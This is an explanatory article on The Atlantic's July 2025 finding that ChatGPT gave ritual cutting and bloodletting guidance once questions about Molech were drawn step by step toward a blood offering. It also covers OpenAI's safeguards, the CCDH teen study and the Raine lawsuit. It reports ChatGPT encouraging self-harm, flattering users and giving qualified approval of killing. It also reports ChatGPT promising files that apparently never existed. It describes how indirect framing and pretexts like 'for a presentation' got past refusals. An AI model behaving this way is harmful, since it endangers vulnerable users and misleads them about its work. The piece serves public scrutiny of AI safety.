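# The Atlantic's July 2025 report that ChatGPT guided self-harm rituals to Molech

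## How ChatGPT was meant to handle self-harm before July 2025

Lila Shroff's Atlantic article *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (24 July 2025) reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had given instructions for cutting, bloodletting rites and devil worship to people who asked it about Molech, an ancient Canaanite god. The report drew attention because the conversations had begun with ordinary questions about religion, and because ChatGPT answered a direct request for cutting instructions with a crisis hotline.

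### Molech

The name Molech comes from the Hebrew Bible. It appears mostly in Leviticus, where the law forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, on pain of death. In the Second Book of Kings, worshippers make children "pass through the fire" at the Tophet, a place in the Valley of Hinnom at Jerusalem, until King Josiah ends the practice. Most scholars take the practice to be child sacrifice.

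Scholars still disagree about what the word "Molech" means. The traditional view is that Molech was a Canaanite god. In 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt proposed that the word names a type of offering, because the same consonants, m-l-k, stand for a kind of sacrifice in inscriptions in Punic, the language of Carthage. On his reading, a parent who gives a child "to Molech" gives it "as a molk-offering". Defenders of the older view point to Leviticus 20:5, which condemns people who go whoring after Molech. That phrase usually refers to worshipping rival gods and doesn't fit an offering well.

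The spelling "Molech" follows the vowels of the Hebrew text, and "Moloch" follows the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation. The King James Version uses both, with Molech in Leviticus and Moloch in Amos 5:26 and Acts 7:43. The image of a bull-headed idol with its arms stretched over a fire dates from the Middle Ages. Christian tradition also turned the god into a demon, and in Milton's *Paradise Lost* he is one of the fiercest of the rebel angels. Landymore's article about Shroff's findings, published on the technology site Futurism, calls him a demon in its headline, *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice*. A web search for Molech therefore returns a mix of scripture, scholarship, poetry and occult writing, and chatbots learn from text on the web.

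### How a chatbot produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of text. The program estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct token more likely. To write an answer, the trained model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model does not look up answers in a store of approved texts. If the text so far resembles a ritual manual, the model is likely to produce more text of the same kind.

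A model at this stage will continue almost any text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer a range of prompts, rates the answers with "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, is part of this process. Refusing is therefore a learned tendency that competes with others, such as being helpful, and nobody can be sure in advance how well it will carry over to requests unlike those in the training.

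Each answer also depends on the conversation so far, because the model's input includes the earlier messages from both the user and ChatGPT. If a chat becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest, possibly without the user's knowledge. The model needs this context to interpret follow-up questions. "Where should I do this?" is unclear on its own, but after several messages about an offering, it is a question about the offering. A question's meaning can change this way within a few messages. In August, OpenAI addressed the separate issue of whether safeguards also weaken over very long conversations.

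### The rule in the Model Spec

The Atlantic quoted OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The quotation comes from the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave. The version in force in July 2025 is dated 11 April, and the next revision in OpenAI's release notes is dated 12 September.

OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Spec by authority. In that version, the self-harm rule is at the top level, "platform", which neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override. Besides refusing, the chatbot should convey that the person is not alone and that help exists, and should advise anyone in imminent danger to seek it immediately. In the rule's only example, a user asks for painless ways to commit suicide, and the approved answer declines, offers sympathy and gives the number of the American crisis line, 988. The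 rule has no example of a user seeking harmful content indirectly, through another subject.

OpenAI allowed gore in the Spec for historical, scientific, news and creative contexts, as well as factual discussion of extremist violence in history or education. It told the chatbot to go along with role-play and creative work without insisting on an objective point of view. But it prohibited "detailed, actionable steps" toward activities that could harm people, even in answer to informational or historical questions. The same rules applied to disguised content, and users could not override a platform-level rule by arguing with the chatbot or assigning it a persona. OpenAI wrote no separate rule for religious ritual. Religion fell under the general guideline that no topic is off limits merely because it is sensitive.

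These provisions are reasonably clear when applied to Molech. ChatGPT could explain the biblical texts at any length and write a bloody sacrifice scene for a novel, but it was not allowed to give steps for drawing real blood. In mixed cases, where someone wants forbidden help for a permissible purpose, the Spec says the chatbot should decline that help and assist with the purpose in some other way. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and ChatGPT should refuse and offer advice on appeals.

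Other passages of the Spec favor answering. The chatbot should refuse only when the rules require it, should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and should not question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI also accepted that the framing of a request can change the answer. For example, the chatbot should not give a thief shoplifting tips, but it should list common methods for a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, even though a thief could use the list. OpenAI called this "not ideal" but judged the alternative impractical. A model that has learned to give curious people the benefit of the doubt may well give it to someone who asks, apparently out of curiosity, how worshippers make a blood offering. On paper, the Spec resolves this conflict, because the model is supposed to default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflict.

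The Spec sets out aims that OpenAI trains its models toward. It does not filter each message, and OpenAI acknowledged in the document that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### The safeguards in practice

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the fullest description of the working safeguards. It appeared on 26 August, a month after Shroff's report, and mixes long-standing measures with newer ones, so it may include some that were not yet in place in July.

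The oldest measure is safety training. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. The model responds to the whole conversation, so in principle it can recognise danger in any wording. But OpenAI's example is someone who writes that they want to hurt themselves. Someone planning an offering to a god doesn't express that wish and may not feel it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether most of its training examples resembled this one. If they did, the model could easily miss the danger in a religious request.

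ChatGPT is also trained to refer users to a crisis line when they express suicidal intent. It directs them to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory elsewhere. Because the referral depends on what users reveal about themselves, someone who shows only curiosity or religious enthusiasm is unlikely to trigger it.

ChatGPT also relies on classifiers, programs separate from the model that score text for harmful content. When they find that an answer goes against the safety training, ChatGPT blocks it automatically, with stricter protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. This layer ought to be the best defence against an indirect request, because it examines the answer, and instructions for cutting are harmful whatever the question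 was. OpenAI conceded that some content had got through, usually because the classifier scored its severity too low.

How well ChatGPT's own classifiers detect self-harm content is not public, but OpenAI has reported figures for a related product, a free classifier that outside developers can use to check text and images, including a model's answers, for several categories of harm. In OpenAI's test on text, it scored 0.826 for detecting self-harm intent and 0.673 for detecting self-harm instructions. The measure combines how many harmful texts a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The results suggest that the classifier was worse at spotting instructions, the kind of content at issue here, than at spotting a person in distress. However, scores for different categories are not strictly comparable, since they depend on how common each kind of text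 is in the test set, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT used this classifier.

OpenAI sent conversations to a small team of human reviewers when it detected plans to harm other people. The team could ban accounts or, if a threat was imminent, involve the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly targeted problems unlike the one The Atlantic reported. In its May 2025 account of model updates, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user", along with questions on high-stakes topics such as suicide. One set of test material came from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI described this set in its February 2025 safety report on GPT-4.5 and also used it to test GPT-4o. For each category of harm, OpenAI chose the 200 conversations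 whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. That method selects for messages that look harmful by themselves, unlike the question "where do you recommend I do this?"

OpenAI's 2025 safety report for o3 and o4-mini, two models that work through a problem before answering, includes a refusal test on which both scored a perfect 1 for avoiding unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions. An older model, o1, scored 0.85. The report also covers "jailbreaks", which are prompts written deliberately to get around a refusal. A user who drifts from a question about Molech to a question about blood is neither asking outright for self-harm instructions nor trying to get around a refusal.

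### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, three months before the Molech conversations, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users, flatter them and encourage them whatever they said. By OpenAI's account, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

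The cause lay in the reward signals. OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, though at the lower "user" level of authority.

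Rolling back the April update to GPT-4o removed the excess sycophancy, but it is less clear how much remained. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, yet its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

Most people were probably still using that restored version in July. Free users had GPT-4o until they reached their usage limit, when ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o also remained the default for paying users, as BGR's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 is available in ChatGPT as of today* (2025) noted in May, but they could choose other models, including GPT-4.1 and, on the Pro and Team plans, o3-pro. OpenAI's release notes list one further change to GPT-4o between the rollback and the release of GPT-5 in August, which concerned image generation. The Atlantic didn't name the model it tested, but it got its results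 on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT, so the model was most likely GPT-4o.

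## What the journalists did and what ChatGPT answered, 22 to 27 July 2025

The Atlantic's test began with a tip from a man who had asked ChatGPT for cultural background while watching a show that mentioned Molech. He ended up prompting it for a ritual offering to the god, and the response alarmed him enough to contact the magazine. Shroff withheld the man's name because he feared consequences at work, though he said he does not work in the tech industry.

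Shroff, whom the podcast The Intersect describes as an assistant editor on the magazine's science, technology and health team, then tried it herself. Two colleagues did the same in separate chats. All three repeatedly got conversations much like the tipster's, on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT. The chats opened with ordinary questions about demons and devils. The one opening message that Shroff quotes expresses only an interest in learning more about Molech.

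The body of the article does not name the two colleagues, but a credit lists Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor in chief, as contributing reporting. At least one reader concluded that he was one of the two. That is plausible, but such a credit can also cover other work.

### Shroff's own conversation

On Tuesday 22 July, Shroff asked ChatGPT to help her create a ritual offering to Molech. Its suggestions included jewellery, hair clippings and a drop of her own blood. She wrote that she wanted to make a blood offering and asked where on her body she should do it. ChatGPT recommended one place, then added a second that it described as riskier but still good enough.

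ChatGPT then gave instructions for cutting at the riskier place, including what to use, how to choose the exact spot and what to avoid. When Shroff wrote that she was a little nervous, ChatGPT responded with a breathing and preparation exercise to calm her before the cut and the words "You can do this!"

ChatGPT was the first to mention blood, in a small and fairly harmless form. Shroff then made it the centre of the offering and asked a question whose answer had to name a body part. ChatGPT's reply added a more dangerous option that she had not asked for. She did not express a wish to hurt herself in the quoted exchange, but by the time she asked where to draw blood she was plainly asking for help with cutting, and the Model Spec's rule against enabling self-harm applied from then on.

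ChatGPT could have stopped when she expressed nervousness, but it treated the feeling as something to get past. When one of her colleagues also admitted to being nervous, in this case about a blood offering, ChatGPT called it a healthy sign that showed the colleague was not taking the matter lightly.

ChatGPT acknowledged that the second place was more dangerous and listed things to avoid. These cautions were about how to self-harm with less risk, and in the passages Shroff quotes, none of them raised the possibility of not doing it.

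### What else the three testers got

Some other answers went further than those Shroff received. In one chat, ChatGPT recommended burning the skin to mark it and presented pain as a way to gain power. In another, it said where on the body to carve a sigil, a symbol supposed to carry magical force. Both practices can leave permanent scars, and neither has any basis in the biblical passages about Molech. ChatGPT was therefore inventing rites and addressing them to the user, whereas the Model Spec allowed it to give historical information about an ancient cult.

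Several of those rites centred on bloodletting, including one that ChatGPT named "The Rite of the Edge". When asked how much blood a person could safely take from themselves for a ritual, it gave a figure and a maximum, and warned in capital letters against exceeding the maximum without medical supervision. It also offered to make one colleague a calendar of future bloodletting.

The devil worship in the headline came mostly from a colleague's question about whether Molech was related to the Christian idea of Satan. ChatGPT answered yes, explained at length, and offered to write a full ritual script combining the two figures and including blood. Elsewhere it suggested an altar with an inverted cross and wrote a three-stanza invocation containing the line "Hail Satan". Early in one chat it wrote hundreds of words about "The Gate of the Devourer", a ritual lasting several days with repeated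 fasting. It also gave detailed instructions for sacrificing large animals.

Much of this is harmless by itself, and writing an invocation to Satan breaks no rule in the Model Spec. Some commenters under Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship* compared the coverage to the panic over Dungeons & Dragons and heavy metal. That comparison is fair for the altar and the chants, but not for the cutting instructions, which would have been just as dangerous without any mention of a god.

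"Murder", the first item in Shroff's headline, needs a similar qualification. A colleague asked whether one can "honorably end someone else's life", and ChatGPT answered that sometimes one can and sometimes one cannot, citing sacrifices in ancient cultures. Many people would say something similar about war or assisted dying. ChatGPT then advised the user on how to behave towards the victim, including looking them in the eyes and asking their forgiveness, which is harder to defend. It also suggested lighting a candle for anyone the user had already killed. The published excerpts contain no method of killing a person. They show a chatbot giving qualified approval to killing and suggesting rituals to accompany it, which is bad enough, but a reader of the headline alone would probably expect something else.

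ChatGPT also repeatedly offered more material and told the tester which phrase to type to receive it. One offer was a printable PDF with an altar layout, sigil templates and a "priestly vow scroll". These offers made escalation easy, because the user no longer had to think of or word the next request. They may also have made the harm harder to detect, since a message asking for the "Furnace and Flame PDF" looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the earlier conversation. Shroff quotes the offers but does not report whether ChatGPT ever produced the files.

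Two exchanges near the end of the article show how readily ChatGPT answered criticism in its role as a spiritual guide. When a colleague remarked that it would make a good cult leader, it offered her a "Ritual of Discernment" to protect her from following any voice blindly, including its own. Asked whether it would give the same answers to a journalist, it replied that a journalist should ask where the line is. Both replies fit the preceding conversation, in which the user had taken the part of a follower, but they are not evidence of how ChatGPT works or what it would do in another chat.

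Shroff concluded that ChatGPT's top priority is to keep people talking by cheering them on. Its answers are consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because they offer little evidence of what its makers intended.

Several Slashdot commenters doubted that ChatGPT's answers mattered, because it had learned the material from texts that anyone can find. But according to Shroff's article, someone who reads about Molech on Wikipedia or watches a video about him can judge the material by the site it appears on, and other people can flag the public page for removal. A chat has no surrounding site and no other readers. One commenter also pointed out that the texts generally don't urge readers to try the rituals. ChatGPT encouraged users to try them and adapted its encouragement to each person.

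### The direct request

Shroff also asked ChatGPT explicitly for instructions on how to cut herself. It gave her information about a suicide and crisis hotline.

This comparison matters more than any of the lurid excerpts. The Molech chats alone could mean that ChatGPT had no working safeguard against self-harm instructions. The comparison shows that it had one, which worked when the request was plain but failed when what amounted to the same request came up in a religious context.

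Shroff does not report how many times she made the direct request, or whether she made it in a new chat or partway through an existing one. If it was in a new chat, the request was worded differently and also had no earlier messages about gods and offerings before it. A cleaner test would have put the blunt question at the end of a Molech conversation and the question about a blood offering at the start of an empty one. Repeating each of the four combinations many times could have separated the effect of the religious framing from the effect of the build-up. The Atlantic was reporting a news story and had no particular reason to run such an experiment, but without one, the comparison shows that the indirect approach worked without showing which part of it was responsible.

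### How far the evidence goes

The article is good evidence that the failure was real and repeatable. After one person came across it by chance, three others reproduced it in separate chats, on more than one version of ChatGPT. OpenAI received portions of the conversations before publication and did not dispute them in its later statement.

Shroff's article does not show how common the failure was. She published excerpts but no full transcripts, and she does not give the number of attempts, the share that produced nothing harmful, the model behind the answers or the length of the chats. Her words for the success rate, "easily" and "repeatedly", could describe nine chats in ten or three in ten. The journalists also started from a subject already known to cause trouble, so their results don't show how often someone with an ordinary question about religion would get such answers. Shroff herself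 writes that very few queries are likely to lead so easily to calls for ritual self-harm.

The missing conversation lengths also matter because they could help explain why the safeguards failed. Harmful answers after hundreds of messages might show that safeguards weaken over a long conversation, while harmful answers after five would suggest that a safeguard failed to detect the request at all. The evidence favours a failure to detect the request, since Shroff's exchange, as quoted, takes only a handful of turns, and Mashable's *ChatGPT told an Atlantic writer how to self-harm in ritual offering* (2025) describes the answers as arriving not long after a simple prompt. But the quoted excerpt may leave turns out, and some of her colleagues' chats clearly ran longer.

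The testers also differed from the users of most concern. They were journalists who knew what they were looking for and pushed the conversation along, and nothing in the article suggests that any of them was at risk. Shroff reports no injury to the testers or to the man who sent the tip. The test could not show what a lonely or delusional user would have typed, or how ChatGPT would have answered. Such a user might have written something that triggered the hotline message early, but might also have taken the encouragement seriously.

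The Atlantic also did not report a comparison with other religions. In a highly rated comment, a Slashdot user asked how ChatGPT would treat self-flagellation or snake handling, both of which some Christians have practised. If ChatGPT had given instructions for those as well, the problem would be how it handled ritual in general, and a fix aimed at Molech or at demons would miss most of it.

The coverage that followed that week relied on The Atlantic's observations and added almost nothing to the evidence. Landymore retold the article for Futurism without a new test, and Mashable's writer said they had not tried to replicate the result. Slashdot summarised a syndicated copy.

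### OpenAI's response

Shroff sent OpenAI portions of the conversations and asked for an interview, which the company declined. The earliest text of her article includes no further response from OpenAI. After publication, Taya Christianson, an OpenAI spokesperson, emailed her a statement, and Shroff added it to the article. Christianson wrote that some conversations with ChatGPT "may start out benign or exploratory" but "can quickly shift" to more sensitive subjects, and that OpenAI was focused on addressing the issue. The statement must have arrived by 26 July, when Slashdot mentioned it.

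OpenAI worded the statement carefully and soon used the same wording again. In the statement, conversations "shift" by themselves, but in Shroff's chat ChatGPT had suggested the blood and volunteered the riskier place to cut, so it caused much of the shift. The statement also doesn't specify what "the issue" was. It could be answers about Molech, indirect requests in general or conversations that drift, and each would need a different fix. Christianson gave no date and described no change.

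Google had been more specific a week earlier, when Shroff reported that a version of its chatbot aimed at teenagers had role-played a rape scene with her. The company called her interactions "far from typical", but told her it had added protections after learning of them. Shroff described this as a whack-a-mole approach to safety, in which companies patch each failure once a journalist finds it.

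The Atlantic has a corporate partnership with OpenAI, which the article disclosed. *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI*, published in The Atlantic when its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, announced the deal, explained that it allows OpenAI's products to refer to the magazine's articles in their answers, for instance by quoting one briefly. The partnership would, if anything, give the magazine a reason to go easy on OpenAI, so it does little to weaken a critical report. Mashable had the opposite interest because its parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April, which Mashable also disclosed.

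### Breitbart's attempt

A few days after the article appeared, the news site Breitbart questioned the free version of ChatGPT and got refusals. Its questions were too few and too blunt to show that Shroff had exaggerated or that OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

Shroff herself reported that ChatGPT refused a blunt request, so similar refusals are consistent with her findings. To challenge those findings, someone would have to ask about the god first, then the offering, and only then the body, as she did. Her article did not include the full transcripts needed to repeat the conversations exactly.

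The Atlantic's *You Should Ask a Chatbot to Make You a Drink* notes that ChatGPT's answers involve some randomness, so the same words can lead to different replies. If a line of questioning produced harmful instructions in one chat out of five, a person who tried it five times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five refusals in a row are therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. It would take about 300 chats without harmful instructions to bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent.

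OpenAI may well have changed something between 22 July and Breitbart's attempt, as companies can adjust a chatbot's instructions or classifiers without announcing it. But confirming a fix would require running the same conversations many times before and after it. The two tests may also have used different models, since free users did not always get GPT-4o.

### Incident 1149

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, recorded the case as number 1149 and dated it 22 July 2025, the day of Shroff's chat. *Incident 1149* is based only on The Atlantic's report, and its editor, Daniel Atherton, used "reportedly" in every sentence of the description. The entry's standard wording lists ChatGPT users as the party allegedly harmed, although Shroff's article describes no injury.

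An automatic classifier put the incident under "exposure to toxic content", within a broader group for discrimination and toxicity, and marked it as unintentional. The label fits only partly, because toxic content is usually something a person comes across, like a hateful post, while ChatGPT wrote these instructions for one reader, answered her follow-up question and encouraged her when she hesitated. The scheme's separate groups for human-computer interaction and AI system failures would each arguably have fitted better. Anyone counting self-harm incidents by category could easily miss this one.

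## Competing explanations and OpenAI's admission, 29 July to 26 August 2025

An account of the Molech chats has to explain both where the rites came from and why ChatGPT's safeguards let them through after blocking Shroff's blunt request for cutting instructions. Most explanations offered over the next month address only one of these questions.

### Where the words came from

Shroff offered the simplest guess, presuming that ChatGPT had learned from much of the text on the internet, including material about demonic self-mutilation. Landymore agreed, and added that a chatbot able to respond to almost anything tends to respond even when it shouldn't. Neither traced a passage to a source, and OpenAI has not published the model's training text.

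On 29 July, Louise Matsakis proposed in WIRED that the source was Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game set in the far future, with novels and a great deal of fan writing online. Molech is a planet in the game. "The Gate of the Devourer", ChatGPT's name for its ritual of repeated fasting, is close to the title of a Warhammer book. Fans often look for PDFs of the rulebooks, which might explain why ChatGPT kept offering PDFs.

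The match goes beyond the planet's name. According to *Molech*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia Lexicanum, an ancient portal to the "Realm of Chaos" lies beneath the planet's capital, and the Emperor once went through it to bargain with the Dark Gods for new powers. A model trained on such text might well associate Molech with gates, dark gods and power.

The book is weaker evidence. In Annandale's *Gates of the Devourer*, giant war machines defend a different planet against an alien swarm, and the publisher's description mentions neither Molech nor a ritual. It is short fiction from 2016, not a novel, according to Author Wars' *Gates of the Devourer*. "Devourer" is also an obvious name for a god to whom people were said to burn their children.

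The spelling "Molech" isn't evidence for the game as the source either. English Bibles usually use it, and in the one opening message that Shroff quotes, the user typed it before ChatGPT did. The game also has a "Moloch", a dead mining world described in Lexicanum's *Moloch II*. Some of ChatGPT's phrases had no match in the game, and others have likelier origins. "Furnace and Flame" fits the biblical Molech, while the inverted cross and "Hail Satan" are standard images of popular Satanism.

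ChatGPT promised PDFs and other files on subjects far from Warhammer. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* describes a Reddit user who spent 16 days working with ChatGPT on an illustrated children's book before learning that the 700-page file did not exist. PC Gamer's writer then asked for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. ChatGPT produced one sample page as a PDF, then stalled and claimed its PDF tools were temporarily unavailable. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT unable to create files or download links or images*, a user working on industrial control software received links to several file-sharing services, and ChatGPT later admitted that no files existed.

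Those users had asked for files, whereas ChatGPT offered the Molech PDFs unprompted. It also made unprompted offers when researchers asked for weight-loss material, proposing to write more as a post, an audio script or a video storyboard and telling them to "just say the word". The Molech PDFs seem to fit the same pattern, and given what happened to the children's book, they may never have existed.

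Warhammer may therefore have supplied some of the vocabulary, most plausibly the gate, but there is little evidence that it supplied anything more. Even a perfect match would not explain the safety failure, because ChatGPT presumably had the same training data when it answered Shroff's other request with a crisis hotline.

A fictional source could have contributed indirectly. If the conversation resembled a fantasy game, the model may have treated it as play, and the Model Spec allowed gore in fiction. However, ChatGPT also warned a tester not to draw more than a certain amount of blood without medical supervision, a warning that would be unnecessary for an imaginary ritual. Some of its answers were therefore plainly about a real body, wherever the language came from.

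### Encouragement and the pull to continue

Shroff also thought ChatGPT's "endlessly servile conversation" made the material more dangerous than the same text on Wikipedia or YouTube. She reported that a colleague told ChatGPT it was much more encouraging than a Google search, and that it later answered that Google gives information, whereas "This is initiation."

The artist and scholar Ben Grosser and his co-author Søren Pold call this manner the "praise/prompt envelope", which Grosser describes in *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking* as affirmation followed by a nudge to continue. The Molech chats contain both parts. ChatGPT praised a nervous tester for taking the offering seriously, and it repeatedly told testers what to type to get the next rite. Grosser and Pold identified the pattern through close reading of ChatGPT's interface, a method that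 can describe the pattern but cannot measure its effect on users.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied how ChatGPT answers vulnerable teenagers. Its report, *Fake Friend* (2025), found follow-up suggestions in 297 of 638 harmful answers, or 47 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how common the nudges were. The report gives no matching figure for harmless answers. ChatGPT may have ended those with an offer just as often, in which case the nudges were a general pattern that continued when the subject became dangerous.

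OpenAI denied trying to keep people talking. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), the company wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and said it hoped satisfied users would subscribe. Return visits also measure engagement, although people return to tools that are useful too.

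The denial and Shroff's description can both be true. Training can produce a tendency that nobody intended, as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users had shown. ChatGPT could therefore have learned to encourage users and offer them more even if no one at the company set out to lengthen conversations.

Sycophancy explains the tone of the Molech chats well, including "You can do this!", the praise for a nervous tester and perhaps the repeated offers. It does not explain why the safeguards failed, because a chatbot that simply agreed with everything would also have agreed to the blunt request. The sycophancy did harm after the model had failed to treat the conversation as one about self-harm.

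### A harmful request in harmless pieces

The best explanation for the contrast between Shroff's two requests is that she reached the harmful guidance indirectly, through religion, in steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

Only someone who reads the messages together can see a person preparing to cut herself and looking for reassurance. Each message could seem harmless on its own. Wanting to learn about Molech is an ordinary interest in history or scripture. A request for help with a ritual offering could come from a novelist, a game designer or a practising pagan, and most offerings hurt nobody. ChatGPT's suggestion of a drop of blood involved no more than a pinprick. The question "Where do you recommend I do this on my body?" could be about a tattoo, and someone who says she is a little nervous could be about to have a job interview.

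The model used the earlier messages to interpret "this" correctly, but it did not apply the rule against enabling self-harm to its answer. Its safety training may have trained it mainly to detect distress or an outright request, and Shroff's messages contained neither.

This account also explains only part of the failure. It covers how indirect requests got through, but not why the second safeguard, the classifiers that were supposed to check ChatGPT's answers, let the cutting instructions pass.

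The Center for Countering Digital Hate study, published on 6 August, shows that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail without any earlier conversation. The researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drugs. They sent each one 20 times to a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, apparently as a standalone message. They classed 638 of the 1,200 answers (53 per cent) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

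All 638 harmful answers came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced them in an average of nearly 18 of every 20 attempts. The other 24 prompts got an acceptable answer every time. Whether the safeguards worked therefore depended mostly on the content and wording of the message, and fairly little on chance.

The group, a campaigning organisation, chose its prompts to probe for failures and defined harm broadly, so the 53 per cent figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT harms ordinary users. Some prompts blatantly asked for dangerous help, while others were close to everyday health questions. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped to settle disagreements, so careless labelling is less of a concern than the choice of prompts.

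The group also held three conversations on the ChatGPT website, using accounts registered to fictional 13-year-olds. Of the 60 prompts in these conversations, 45 led to harmful answers. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming that the request was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". Like the interest in Molech, these claims gave a harmless reason for the question without making the answer any safer. The conversations may have had a higher rate of harmful answers than the single messages because the researchers could push past refusals, though they suggest that ChatGPT's hidden standing instructions may also have made it more compliant.

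One of the fictional teenagers received advice on cutting herself "safely" within two minutes of registering. A suicide plan came after 65 minutes and suicide notes after 72. The researchers were working through a list of prompts, so those times partly reflect when they reached each subject and can't be read as a record of safeguards wearing down. The two-minute failure is more informative because the safeguards had little time to wear down.

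O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) covered the study for the Associated Press in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, after reviewing more than three hours of the conversations. OpenAI sent them almost the same statement it had given Shroff in July, about conversations that begin harmlessly and then shift. The main difference was that OpenAI had removed the word "quickly".

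That description fits Shroff's chats fairly well, but it doesn't fit most of the new study, because the 1,200 test messages had no benign opening to shift from. OpenAI also told the reporters that it was working on tools to "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress". Such tools might help a depressed teenager, but they would probably have missed Shroff, whose only sign of unease was a little nervousness about a ritual.

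### The Raine lawsuit and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing the family, summarises the complaint. The Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months, and that it encouraged his most negative thoughts and, on his last night, gave him practical help with suicide. They claim that he and ChatGPT exchanged up to 650 messages a day, according to the news report *Teen killed himself after ‘months of encouragement from ChatGPT’, lawsuit claims*.

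The same day, OpenAI published a post on its safeguards, the main source for how they worked. The company did not name Adam Raine, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned. It admitted that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

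OpenAI did not explain why this happens. A likely reason is that in a long conversation the model continues from thousands of words of its own earlier answers, and a pattern of warmth and agreement in them can outweigh its safety training. If most of the training examples were short, the model would also have had little training in refusing late in a conversation.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the Raine family's accusation that OpenAI made design choices that put engagement ahead of safety. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed. OpenAI said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, while the Raines say the product's normal behaviour was the danger. Both could have contributed, since a chatbot that encourages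 people to stay will have more long conversations. In August 2025, no court had tested the Raines' allegations.

OpenAI's admission may not explain the Molech chats. The post did not mention Molech, religion or The Atlantic, and Shroff's article does not show that her chats were long enough for the safeguards to weaken.

By the family's account, Adam Raine discussed suicide openly for weeks, and the worst failure came after months of conversation. Shroff never said in her messages that self-harm was her aim, and ChatGPT failed soon after she asked about a blood offering. A company could test for the first problem by repeating a plain request for self-harm instructions after hundreds of messages, and for the second by seeking the same instructions through questions about religion in a new chat. Passing one test would be weak evidence of passing the other. Training on longer conversations might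 help the model keep refusing without teaching it to recognise a dangerous ritual.

Two less noticed passages in OpenAI's post fit the Molech chats better. In one, OpenAI admits that its classifiers sometimes underrated the severity of content. This could explain how cutting instructions written in the language of worship reached the testers, but OpenAI has not disclosed how its classifiers scored those answers or whether they flagged them.

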